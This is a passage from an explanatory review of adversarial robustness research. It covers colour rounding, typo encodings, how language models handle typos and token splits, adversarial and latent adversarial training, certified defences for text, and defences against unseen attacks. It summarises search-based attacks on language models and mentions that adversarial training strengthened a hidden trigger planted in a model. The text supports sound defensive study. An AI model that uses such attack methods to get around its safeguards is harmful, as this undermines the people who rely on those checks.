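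Rounding colours more coarsely leaves fewer steps to cross. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on CIFAR-10 by retraining an ordinary network on rounded images and attacking it with a maximum change of 2/255:

| Levels per colour | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.38% | 46.44% |
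| 8 | 92.27% | 28.13% |
| 32 | 94.81% | 6.10% |
| 256 (no rounding) | 95.01% | 4.20% |

Stability and fidelity conflict here too. Rounding raised the accuracy of adversarially trained networks attacked at 8/255 by less than two points at best. Choosing the codes to suit the colours in the dataset did not help much either.

Rounding worked far better on MNIST, where nearly every pixel is close to black or white. Rounding to two levels raised an ordinary network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 75.39% at a maximum change of 0.3, or to 80.91% after retraining. Chen and colleagues also proved some of this robustness by listing every encoding an attacker could reach. They certified 96.43% of the test digits at a maximum change of 0.1.

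When pixels could change by up to 0.3, only 4.31% of the digits were certified. If black and white are the two codes, a change of 0.1 can flip only pixels between 0.4 and 0.6, but 0.3 can flip any pixel between 0.2 and 0.8. As a result, 95.67% of the digits had more than 2²⁵ reachable encodings, and the program stopped without certifying them. On CIFAR-10, with 300 colour codes, a typical image had about 300²⁷⁶ reachable encodings, a number with 684 digits.

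### Guarantees and hidden gradients

Any encoding with sudden steps obstructs gradient-based attacks, with or without a guarantee, so a failed gradient attack is weak evidence that the encoding works. A guarantee requires knowing every code that an attacker can reach and having a classifier that answers correctly on all of them. With typos, there are usually few enough codes to check, but thermometer codes on photographs have far too many, and the 2018 attacks found some that the classifier got wrong.

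The difference comes partly from the perturbation set. Scrambling divides words into separate families, so an encoder can give each family its own code. Typos link many words into chains, but an encoder can cut these chains at rare words with little harm. Colour values form one chain, since 100 and 102 can both become 101, and so on along the whole scale. Under a maximum-change limit, an encoding of single colour values is perfectly stable only if it gives them all the same code, which erases the picture.

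Codes can also be used at the network's output. In *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Verma and Swami gave each class a long string of bits that differs from every other class's string in many places. An attacker must then change many of the network's outputs to change the predicted class. But the altered images still reach the network, so there is no short list of codes to check, and the evidence for this defence comes from testing it against attacks.

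## Do these defences work for today's language models?

Jones and colleagues built their encoding for BERT, which misclassified most sentences when a search program chose the typos. Today's leading language models are hundreds of times larger and have trained on huge amounts of text, including many misspellings. Ordinary typos in English usually lower their accuracy by only a few per cent, but inputs found by a deliberate search can still make them fail on most questions. A modified form of adversarial training helps, but proofs of robustness cover only small networks or a few edits.

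### Ordinary typos

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models, each with about 1 to 13 billion weights, in 12 languages. Their program imitates human typos by replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adding or dropping a letter, or swapping two letters typed by different hands. It alters long words more often than short ones. It leaves numbers unchanged so that a typo cannot change the answer to a maths problem.

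One typo for every ten words lowered the average score of the smallest Gemma 3 model by 9.9% of its original value, and that of the largest by 3.7%. Larger OLMo 2 models also lost less than smaller ones. The three Qwen3 models lost 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7%, with no clear benefit from size. Extra training to follow instructions raised scores on clean text, but neither this training nor adding worked examples to the prompt made the models more robust to typos.

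The language mattered at least as much as the size. Typos lowered the average Qwen3 score by 5.6% in English and 17.5% in Bengali. Gemma 3's score rose by 2.0% in English but fell by 11.9% in Russian.

To check how realistic their typos were, Zhao and colleagues compared them with two other kinds of error. They gave a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion weights maths problems containing each kind. The table gives its accuracy:

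| Typos per 100 words | Random letters | Imitated keyboard typos | Errors from Wikipedia's edit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.9% | 53.8% | 53.3% |
| 40 | 26.0% | 42.7% | 36.2% |
| 70 | 12.0% | 38.8% | 16.4% |

At the lowest rate, the realistic errors did less harm than the random ones. Zhao and colleagues think this is probably because the model's training data contained similar errors. At the highest rate, the real Wikipedia errors were almost as harmful as random letters. The Wikipedia collection also includes some edits that replace a word with one of a different meaning, so it doesn't test typos alone.

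Some apparent fragility comes from how researchers score the answers. In *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025), Yao, Chen and colleagues added irregular spacing to multiple-choice prompts, such as an extra space after "Answer:". A small Gemma 3 model's accuracy on one test fell from 43% to 0%. It returned to over 40% when they clarified the prompt and restricted the model's output to permitted answers. The spacing had mostly disrupted the form of the model's answers, which had to match the expected text exactly to count as correct.

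### Korean typing errors

Korean script groups letters into blocks that each represent a syllable. One wrong keystroke can turn a block into a different valid syllable or break it into loose letters. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Lee and Lee (2026) introduced five kinds of typing error into 35,030 four-choice exam questions. They altered between 5% and 25% of the syllables in each question and left the answer choices unchanged.

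The table gives accuracy when the letters within a syllable were out of order, averaged over the five error rates. Lee and Lee also tried correcting the questions with a separate program first, and asking the model to reason step by step.

| Model | Clean | With errors | With errors, after correction | Clean, step by step | With errors, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 3.5, 2.4 billion weights | 41.9% | 38.4% | 37.7% | 45.2% | 41.1% |
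| EXAONE 3.5, 7.8 billion weights | 47.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 49.7% | 44.8% |
| A.X 3.1 Light | 49.5% | 46.2% | 44.0% | 57.1% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 50.5% | 46.4% | 45.7% | 53.7% | 47.5% |

The larger EXAONE model was more accurate than the smaller one in every column, but the errors lowered its accuracy by 5.8 points, compared with 3.5 for the smaller model. Two much larger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights, also lost accuracy to errors within syllables. Lee and Lee conclude that size does not protect a model from such errors. Their results show that large models remain vulnerable, but comparing two EXAONE models can't establish how robustness changes with size in general.

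The correction program mostly failed to help, because it missed many syllables that were valid but wrong and sometimes changed the meaning of a damaged question. Step-by-step reasoning helped every model, but it also helped on clean exam questions. The gap between clean and altered questions shrank for only one of the four models, so reasoning didn't make most of them less sensitive to errors.

Reasoning also makes the answers much longer. Lee and Lee therefore trained a simple linear classifier to detect typing errors from a model's internal values. Even for a kind of error missing from its training data, the classifier scored the altered question higher than a clean one in about 91% to 94% of random pairs. Asking for step-by-step reasoning only on flagged questions made the output about 37% shorter than reasoning on every question, and kept most of the gain on altered questions.

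Deleting spaces makes Korean harder for people to read, but it lowered the models' average accuracy by at most 0.3 points. A change that makes text harder for people to read therefore doesn't always make models much less accurate.

### The same text in different pieces

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser divides it into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. The model then converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A typo can turn one familiar token into several unfamiliar ones, so part of the harm could come from the new division rather than the wrong letter itself.

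Researchers can test the division separately by leaving the text unchanged and splitting it differently, for example giving the model "prob" and "able" instead of "probable". Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, went further and made every character of a set of school maths problems a separate token:

| Model and number of weights | Usual tokens | One token per character |
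|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 93.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 58.9% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 82.8% | 69.6% |

Larger models clearly did better here. Unfamiliar tokens may therefore explain much of the accuracy that small models lose to typos, but this explanation fits large models less well.

Zhuo and colleagues also inserted invisible characters into the problems, as a way to stop students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot. Adding one random invisible character after every visible one lowered the accuracy of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights from 95.6% to 57.5%, and adding three lowered it to 2.2%. The accuracy of DeepSeek-Reasoner, which reasons at length before answering, fell less, from 94.4% to 88.5% with one character and 70.6% with three. Telling the Qwen3 model to remove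 the extra characters before solving the problem raised its accuracy from 57.5% to 72.8%, so some of the failures were easy to prevent.

A visible letter "A" after every character did far more harm than one invisible character, and reduced the Qwen3 model's accuracy to 3.2%. The tokeniser had often merged the extra letters with their neighbours. When Zhuo and colleagues forced it to keep every character separate, this unusually large drop disappeared.

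### How a change spreads through the layers

The tolerance for unusual divisions of text into tokens develops during training, even though training uses only the standard division of each text. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) tested OLMo 2, a model with 7 billion weights, at successive stages of its training. They gave it programming problems divided in the standard way and in random alternative ways, and compared its internal values at the last token in each layer.

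As training progressed, the average difference shrank in every plotted layer except the last, where it grew. Typos produced the same pattern. The last layer only rescales the values from the layer before it, so the growth there may partly reflect that rescaling. The differences never vanished, and they affected the answers. The model solved some problems only when their text was divided in an unusual way.

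In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of six kinds of change to encyclopaedia text on four GPT-2 models and two Qwen2.5 models, all far smaller than today's leading models. They measured how much each model's output changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the smallest GPT-2 model, keyboard typos in 5% of characters changed the output by 0.51, compared with 0.18 for replacing 5% of tokens at random and 0.13 for replacing 5% of words with synonyms. The 5% rates are not equivalent, because changing 5% of characters alters about 23% of five-letter words.

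Typos also produced some of the largest changes in the internal values. But a typo can change the number of tokens, which moves every later token to a new position. The comparison is then between values for different words, so it overstates how much the typo changed the model's processing of each word.

### Chance and deliberate search

These experiments use random typos, so they measure average performance under noise rather than robust accuracy, and a model that handles a thousand such typos may still fail on another.

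Chan and colleagues compared replacement tokens chosen by a search with random ones. They picked random positions in a text, used gradients to list 50 promising replacements for each, then tried these and kept the most harmful. They also put random tokens in the same positions. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the average loss per token was 3.92 on the original text. With replacements in up to 5% of positions, it rose to 4.81 for random tokens and 5.38 for chosen ones. Part of each rise comes from the low probability of the replacement tokens themselves. However, the generated text also differed more with chosen tokens, by 0.25 compared with 0.18 for random ones, and all six models showed the same pattern.

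A full search would also choose the positions, so the true gap between chance and the worst case is wider. However, this attack can replace a word with an unrelated one, which a reader would notice. It therefore shows how much more damage a search does than random changes, but does not measure robustness to small changes.

Recent models can also lose most of their accuracy when an attacker searches for inputs that cause errors. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tested eight models that do their intermediate reasoning in lists of numbers instead of written words. Adversarial inputs lowered every model's accuracy by at least 80% of its original value, so a model that had answered half the questions correctly would answer at most a tenth correctly under attack.

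### Is a separate typo encoding still useful?

A large model probably doesn't need an encoding to handle everyday typos in English. Jones and colleagues' encoding lowered BERT's accuracy on text without typos by about 10 points, which is more than most current models lose when one word in ten has a typo. The encoding would also work poorly in a chatbot because it replaces rare words with common ones, and a chatbot may have to repeat a name exactly or correct a line of code.

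A robust encoding may be worth the loss of accuracy on clean text for a classifier that people have a reason to deceive, such as a spam filter. A larger model may withstand more random typos, but its developer still doesn't know its worst-case accuracy. With an encoding, the developer can calculate that accuracy for a defined set of typos.

Developers who want to improve average performance can instead add altered copies of the training examples. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026), a survey, reports that this noticeably improves robustness to natural variation and takes little computation.

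### Why adversarial training fits text badly

Projected gradient descent can raise a pixel's value by two steps out of 255, whereas it cannot move a letter slightly towards another letter. The gradient shows which change to an embedding would raise the loss, but the changed embedding usually matches no token in the vocabulary. The attacker therefore has to test real replacements, and the number of combinations grows quickly. If each word in a 20-word sentence can be kept or replaced with one of ten substitutes, the sentence has 11²⁰ versions, or about 7 × 10²⁰.

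Typos can also change the length of the input. An altered image has the same number of pixels as the original, so we can write it as x + δ. But if a typo splits one token into three, no δ of the original size can describe the change.

The usual way around both problems is to attack the embeddings. The program converts the original sentence into numbers, then uses projected gradient descent to find a small δ to add to them, as it would for an image. The altered numbers need not correspond to any real sentence.

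*Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) compared this shortcut with a search over real words. The researchers trained BERT to classify long film reviews and attacked it with four programs that substitute words. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded. The last row shows the result for a simpler method, which adds reviews machine-translated into another language and back to the training data.

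| Training | Clean accuracy | Successful attacks | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.49% | 63.8% | 79 minutes |
| Adversarial, real word substitutions | 92.70% | 49.2% | 1,494 minutes |
| Adversarial, embeddings | 93.80% | 66.2% | 158 minutes |
| Back-translated reviews | 93.44% | 41.6% | 211 minutes |

Attacking the embeddings took about a tenth as long as the word search and slightly improved clean accuracy, but did not make the model more robust to word substitutions. The attack's radius was only 0.003 in Euclidean distance, and replacing a word probably moves its embedding much further. Back-translation, which involves no attack, was the most effective defence on these reviews. On a collection of short reviews, it did only about as well as the word search.

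### Attacking the inner layers

Latent adversarial training makes the change further inside the model. We split the model into an early part f, which turns the text into internal values, and a later part g, which turns those values into an answer. The goal is then to

minimise over the weights: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

If f is only the embedding step, this is the same as training on altered embeddings. According to *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), the method is meant to avoid the computation needed to search for harmful tokens.

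In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) give a further reason for changing a model's internal states during training. Deeper layers represent the meaning of a text more compactly than the words do, so a small change there may trigger a failure that would take a very long time to find by searching through texts. They don't expect real attackers to have access to those layers, and many of the altered states could never arise from real text. They hope that training on these states will also protect the model against inputs that nobody has thought to test.

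They tried this on DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, which had to recognise descriptions of people being injured. They attacked the third of its 24 layers during training and then tested the model on misleading passages that people had written. To compare methods, they plotted the best combinations of clean and robust performance and measured the area under the curve. The improvement in this area was 1.1% greater than with attacks on the embeddings, a small gain. In some experiments with a larger language model, adversarial training of either kind strengthened a hidden trigger that they had planted in the model.

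A radius in embeddings or inner layers also doesn't correspond in any simple way to changes in text. If a model withstands a change of 0.003 in its embeddings, we can't work out from that how many typos it withstands.

### Does a larger model resist attack better?

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied classifiers built from two families of language model, Pythia (about 8 million to 12 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). Their main attack searches for ten tokens to add to the end of a text. A reader would usually notice the added tokens, so this attack is quite different from making a few typos, but the study gives the clearest evidence on how a model's size affects its resistance to search-based attacks.

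Without adversarial training, larger models were harder to attack on only some tasks. When the Pythia models classified film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. When the task was classifying spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size gave the Qwen2.5 models some protection on two tasks and no clear protection on the other two.

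Adversarial training worked at every model size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model to make 200 new examples, added them to a growing pool, and trained the model on a mixture of 1,000 attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in most adversarial training on images.

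Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall because each round took longer. At every size tested, if attacker and defender both doubled their computation, the attack succeeded more often. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage, but the trend would have to continue well beyond the sizes they measured.

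No model trained against tokens added to the end of a text reliably resisted tokens added to the beginning. Developers of leading models also use adversarial training against prompts meant to make a model break its rules, but determined attackers still find prompts that succeed.

### Proofs for word substitutions

Researchers have adapted interval bounds to text classifiers, but only for narrow kinds of change, and *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) explains why. In 2019, Jia and colleagues showed how to handle synonyms by giving each word a short list of allowed replacements, finding the lowest and highest value of each number in the embedding across that list, and passing those ranges through the network.

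Suppose a word has the embedding (0.2, 0.9) and its one synonym has (0.4, 0.7). Interval bounds cover both with the ranges 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.7 to 0.9. These ranges also include (0.4, 0.9), which belongs to neither word, so the bounds are valid but loose. The looseness may be tolerable for close synonyms. But if an attacker may replace any character with any other, the ranges at each position must cover the whole alphabet, so they include every possible text of that length and no proof can succeed. Inserted or deleted characters are even harder to handle, because interval bounds assume an input of fixed length.

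These proofs worked on small networks, such as those with one convolutional layer, after training designed to keep the ranges narrow. BERT has many more layers, and developers start from pretrained weights, which were not trained to keep the ranges narrow. The ranges widen with each layer until they are too wide to prove anything. BERT's attention mechanism widens them further because it multiplies quantities that depend on the same words. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, x × x lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic that treats the two factors as unrelated gives −1 to 1.

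Altinisik and colleagues also note that interval methods require changes to a model's structure, which are hard to make after the model has been trained. Shi and colleagues (2020) and Bonaert and colleagues (2021) developed tighter bounds for transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, but these bounds covered synonym substitutions, not typos.

### Proofs for edits

Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead limit how much a network's scores can change per edit, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character anywhere in the text. If one edit can change the lead of the correct class by at most G, then

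number of edits certified = (lead of the correct class) / G, rounded down

With G = 1 and a lead of 2.6, no two edits can change the answer. This is the same idea as a Lipschitz certificate for images, but it needs a distance that works for texts of different lengths. Inside the network, where each character has become a list of numbers, the method lines up the two sequences in the way that gives the smallest total distance. Each matched pair adds the distance between its two lists, and each unmatched list adds its own size. The method then divides each layer's output by the layer's largest possible rate of change, so G never exceeds 1.

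They tested the method on networks with a single convolutional layer that read text one character at a time. For one edit, they could also find the exact robust accuracy by running the network on every altered version. For each kind of text, the table shows the network for which the rate limit certified the highest accuracy at one edit. On short film reviews, intervals did better on another network, where they certified 33.94%.

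| Texts | Clean accuracy | Exact robust accuracy, 1 edit | Certified by intervals, 1 edit | Certified by rate limit, 1 edit | Certified by rate limit, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 74.80% | 62.07% | 29.10% | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| Short film reviews | 69.69% | 45.22% | 19.00% | 18.69% | 1.83% |
| Long film reviews | 74.57% | 67.43% | 61.50% | 31.37% | 5.90% |
| Fake news (50 articles) | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 91.33% | 75.33% |

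For one edit, trying every version is the best of the three methods if there is time. It gives the exact answer, and the interval method takes even longer because it also has to run part of the network on every version. A news text has up to 85,686 one-edit versions, which took about 29 seconds to check, while the rate limit took about a hundredth of a second. With two edits there are far too many versions to try, and only the rate limit still gives a certificate.

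The limit also greatly lowers clean accuracy. On short film reviews held out from the training data, networks with the limit reached 63% to 67%, compared with 86% to 89% for similar networks without it. However, none of the answers from the networks without the limit could be certified.

The method would be difficult to extend to current language models. Changing one letter can make a tokeniser split a word quite differently, and nobody has a useful limit on the effect. Standard transformers also have no finite maximum rate of change, so G would be infinite unless developers changed the design.

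Randomised smoothing avoids this difficulty because it treats the classifier as a black box. *AdaptDel* (2025) is one of the methods that delete random parts of a text instead of adding noise to it. It runs the classifier on many shortened copies and returns the most common answer. Suppose each word has a 90% chance of being deleted, and an attacker replaces one word. That word is missing from 90% of the copies, and the original text would produce those copies with the same probability. The replacement can therefore change the share of copies that give any particular answer by at most 10 percentage points.

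For r edits, the largest possible change in an answer's share of the vote is 1 − 0.9ʳ. If an answer has 95% of the vote, five edits can remove at most 41 points, which leaves a majority of 54%. Six edits could remove 47 points and end the majority, so the certificate covers at most five edits. As with images, the result holds only with high probability.

The certificate covers insertions, deletions and replacements for any classifier, including a large transformer, provided the model can still classify the text after most of it is deleted. At a deletion rate of 90%, a sentence of 20 words keeps two on average. Classifiers can handle such heavy deletion better in long articles than in short sentences, so *AdaptDel* lets the deletion rate vary with the input.

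The number of typos that a certificate for five edits covers depends on the units that the program deletes. If the units are words, a misspelt word counts as one edit however many letters are wrong. If they are tokens, a typo that turns one token into four counts as four edits (one replacement and three insertions), so the certificate covers only one such typo.

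## What happens when the change is not one the defence was built for?

A developer builds a defence for a chosen perturbation set, but an attacker has no reason to stay inside that set. An image classifier may receive a warped or recoloured picture, and a model with a typo defence may receive a review with an extra sentence. Neither the training nor the proof covers such inputs, so only experiments can show how well a defence works on them.

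### Training against one attack and facing another

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 network against Euclidean changes of up to 0.5 and then attacked it in four ways. The network classified 91.17% of unaltered images correctly, and 69.70% under the kind of attack used in training. Its accuracy fell to 44.94% when the attack shifted the picture's colours, 28.41% when it changed each pixel value by up to 8/255, and 2.08% when it warped the picture by moving pixels slightly. The network classified only 1.24% of images correctly under every one of the four attacks.

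Part of the reason is how far these changes can move an image. Changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, more than three times the training radius. Warping can also move an image a long way, because slightly shifting a sharp edge turns some dark pixels light, even though a person would hardly notice the shift.

A network trained instead against maximum changes had the same weakness. Its accuracy was 50.98% under the kind of attack it was trained against and 6.34% under warping. It classified only 1.31% of images correctly under all twelve attacks in a set that included artificial snow and kaleidoscope patterns.

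Robustness to one kind of change can reduce robustness to another. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reported this for some networks trained against elastic deformation, which stretches parts of a picture. It also found that the size of the changes affects how well robustness transfers, and recommended testing every defence on several kinds and sizes of attack. Even within one kind of attack, the method of Sinha and colleagues lost its advantage when the attacker could make larger changes.

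*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that on one simple task, a network can hardly resist both small changes to every pixel value and small shifts of the picture. The picture is a grid of numbers, one of which is a strong clue to the class. The rest are weak clues that work well only in combination. A network that relies on the strong clue can withstand small changes to every number. But an attacker who can shift the picture by up to three pixels in each direction can move that clue to any of 49 positions and hide it among the weak ones.

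The network can resist shifting by ignoring all 49 positions and using the weak clues elsewhere. Small changes to the weak clues then add up, as in the linear classifier, and can reverse the answer. Real pictures may not have this structure, so the proof shows only that resisting shifts can conflict with resisting small changes.

Training carries over to some new changes that resemble the old ones. Zimmerli and colleagues continued training a ResNet-50 on pictures overlaid with faint geometric masks, then tested it on masks made of five-sided and twenty-sided shapes that had not appeared in training. These masks caused errors on 38.7% and 46.8% of the images that the original network had classified correctly, but on less than 16% after the extra training. Masks in unfamiliar colours still caused many more errors. Varying the shapes and colours during training helped, but accuracy on ordinary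 ImageNet pictures fell from 80% to between 75% and 77%.

Results are uneven outside image recognition as well. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) tested programs that detect network intrusions. Training these programs to recognise adversarial traffic as a separate class cut the average success rate of attacks from 56% to 25%, but the improvement varied by attack.

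### Adding attacks as they appear

Dai and colleagues also studied how a developer could respond when someone publishes a new attack on a network already in use. Training a new network against every known attack took them up to 61 hours. In continual robust training, the developer instead updates the existing network. Their updates used 10 passes through the training data, compared with 100 in the original training.

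Warping, maximum changes and recolouring were introduced one at a time to the network trained on Euclidean changes. Updating it on only the newest attack undid much of the earlier training. The update for warping lowered accuracy under the Euclidean attack from 69.70% to 45.45%. The update for maximum changes then lowered accuracy under warping from 54.50% to 11.17%.

To reduce these losses, they add a penalty:

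loss = (loss on the attacked image) + λ × (largest distance that the attack can move the scores)

The distance is the Euclidean distance between the network's class scores for the original image and those for the altered one. λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty resembles the one in TRADES, which penalises changes in the class probabilities instead.

The penalty comes from a theorem that compares two attacks by the largest distance each can move an image's scores, averaged over the images. The difference between the losses under the two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of these two averages, plus a sampling error. Keeping the scores steady under both attacks therefore keeps the two losses close. But nobody can measure how far an undiscovered attack will move the scores, so the theorem gives no guarantee against one.

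In the experiments, the penalty helped against attacks that the network had not yet been trained on. Using it in the initial training raised accuracy under warping from 2.08% to 48.23%, and the share of images classified correctly under all four attacks from 1.24% to 31.27%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than two percentage points, but the initial training took about twice as long.

The table shows the networks after training on all four attacks. The time for the network trained from scratch includes only the passes up to its best result.

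| Training | Clean accuracy | Average over the four attacks | Correct under all four | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates on the newest attack only | 90.41% | 42.26% | 2.49% | 16.1 |
| Updates on a random known attack for each batch | 86.64% | 54.41% | 29.44% | 15.7 |
| The same, with the penalty throughout | 87.62% | 58.85% | 34.92% | 26.9 |
| Updates on the worst known attack for each image | 83.64% | 57.71% | 36.02% | 26.8 |
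| From scratch, worst attack for each image | 84.30% | 54.18% | 37.44% | 61.1 |

Training on the old attacks along with the new one accounts for most of the improvement. The penalty adds 5.5 points to the share of images the model still classifies correctly under all four attacks. Updating the model on the worst attack for each image, without any penalty, does about a point better than that in almost the same total time. However, its accuracy on unaltered images is four points lower. The case for the penalty is therefore strongest before a developer learns of a new attack.

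Continual training also did less well elsewhere. On CIFAR-100 and on Imagenette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet, training from scratch gave better final results.

Even the best network in the table fails on more than 60% of images under at least one of four attacks, and an attacker could use others. Among networks trained on only one kind of attack, the highest accuracy that Dai and colleagues report against all twelve attacks is 8.36%. That network was trained on maximum changes with a different penalty, based on random noise. The penalty lowered its accuracy under maximum changes from 50.98% to 40.59%.

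### Certified text models and meaning

A certificate comes with an explicit perturbation set, so a user can check what it covers. In *The King is Naked*, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) argue that the usual sets are wrong for text. Researchers borrowed the norm ball from work on images and placed it around each word's embedding. Nearly all the points in such a ball match no word, yet a single adversarial point among them can block a proof, even though nobody could type it. The ball may also contain words with opposite meanings, because embeddings often place words such as "good" and "bad" close together.

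Allowing only real words solves the first of these problems, but the set of allowed changes is still narrow. A classifier that correctly handles every synonym substitution in "the movie was good" may still fail on "an enjoyable thriller", which shares none of its words or structure.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska tested whether the usual kind of robustness helps with such differences. They trained small film-review classifiers, each with about 40,000 weights, some with ordinary training and others with interval bounds and a maximum-change radius of 0.001 or 0.01 in the embeddings. They then used templates to make new sentences that negated an opinion, mixed praise with blame or were sarcastic. The table gives average accuracy over 20 networks of each kind.

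| Network and training | Negation | Mixed sentiment | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, ordinary | 40.3% | 47.1% | 51.4% |
| Fully connected, intervals at 0.001 | 38.5% | 29.2% | 43.3% |
| Fully connected, intervals at 0.01 | 42.5% | 28.2% | 44.1% |
| Convolutional, ordinary | 37.5% | 47.6% | 48.0% |
| Convolutional, intervals at 0.001 | 49.5% | 54.0% | 63.5% |
| Convolutional, intervals at 0.01 | 47.2% | 44.9% | 16.5% |

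Random guessing would average 50%. Interval training clearly hurt the fully connected networks on mixed sentiment. It clearly helped the convolutional networks on negation, but not enough to beat random guessing. The sarcasm results for interval-trained convolutional networks varied so much between networks that their averages mean little.

The experiment found that robustness to small changes in the embeddings doesn't give a network the ability to handle negation or sarcasm, but it can't show that certified training destroys that ability, because these networks lacked it even with ordinary training. The radii were also tiny compared with the width of the embedding space, which was about 3.17, and the networks were far smaller than any in current use.

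BERT, which had no robust training, did much better. It scored 79.3% on negation, 69.7% on mixed sentiment and about 84.5% on sarcasm, although its accuracy on ordinary reviews was about the same as that of the small networks. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suspect that the difference comes from BERT's pretraining on large amounts of text.

They propose measuring semantic robustness instead. The tester chooses a linguistic rule, such as negation, and uses it to generate sentences whose correct labels are known. If p is the model's performance on the original task and p′ its average performance on the generated sentences, the model is robust to the rule when

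p′ ≥ p − τ

where τ is a small tolerance. The correct answer may change under this definition. A classifier that gives "the movie was good" and "the movie was not good" the same label is stable but wrong, and semantic robustness counts it as wrong.

This is closer to what people want from a language model, but it no longer covers the worst case. Because p′ is an average, a model can pass the test and still fail on sentences an attacker picks. Someone also has to write the templates and check the labels. Training a model to do well on the test is not easy either. In one test, adding negated sentences to the training data raised average accuracy on unseen negations from 49.2% to 54.9% but lowered it on ordinary reviews from 90.4% to 88.4%.

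### Why merging words can't absorb a new sentence

The typo encoding of Jones and colleagues replaces each word with a code and keeps the codes in the original order:

encoding of (x₁, …, x_L) = (code of x₁, …, code of x_L)

Merging words into shared codes can hide a change only if the change keeps the number and order of words the same. If someone adds "My brother hated it" to a favourable review, the classifier receives four more codes no matter how the encoder groups the vocabulary.

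An encoder that worked on whole texts could in principle give a text and its extended versions the same code, but if an attacker may insert any sentence, the encoder is useless because every text must then have the same code. Inserting one sentence turns an empty text into a one-sentence text, so these two must share a code. Inserting another produces a two-sentence text, which must share it too, and so on for texts of any length.

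If an attacker may add only one of 100 known sentences to the end of a review, a tester can run the classifier on all 100 results for each encoding of the review. This gives an exact answer, but it is feasible because the list is short. Merging words in the encoding does not remove the effect of the added sentence.

Rearranged syntax causes a similar problem. If an encoder sorted the codes alphabetically, reordering the words would not change the encoding, but "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" would get the same encoding. Sorting would also fail to match "the dog bit the man" with "the man was bitten by the dog", which has the same meaning but more words. To merge texts by meaning, the encoder would have to work out what each one means, which is most of the classifier's task.

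### Are norm balls worth defending?

Critics of norm balls point out that real attackers don't stay within them. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) describes a dashboard photograph of a red traffic light that a network classifies as green after one pixel is changed to green, and a road sign on which someone has altered the digit 3. Like the stop sign with stickers, both pictures lie outside a small maximum-change ball.

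Norm balls can also give the attacker more power than is realistic, depending on where people use the network. Someone who puts a sticker on a sign can't adjust every pixel that the camera records, though someone who uploads a picture to get past a content filter can.

*Position* (2025) warns that users may take "guaranteed" to mean more protection than a certificate gives, and that this expectation can itself be a security risk.

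In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend norm-ball robustness as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. They concede that few practitioners use certified defences and that companies deploy fragile models anyway. But they argue that if faint noise can change a network's answer, the network must be relying on something unrelated to the subject of the picture. On this view, a trustworthy network needs norm-ball robustness, but that robustness is not enough. The results of Dai and colleagues confirm that it is not enough, since a network can resist changes within one norm ball fairly well and fail almost completely under warping.

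Mangal and colleagues also doubt that anyone can replace the norm ball with a formal definition of "looks the same to a person". A second network could classify two pictures as similar or different, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, and a proof that relied on the second network would be worthless. This is a good argument against certifying similarity in general but a weaker one for norm balls, because other perturbation sets can also be defined exactly. Jones and colleagues defined one for typos, and Mangal and colleagues cite work that defines one for rotations by limiting the angle.

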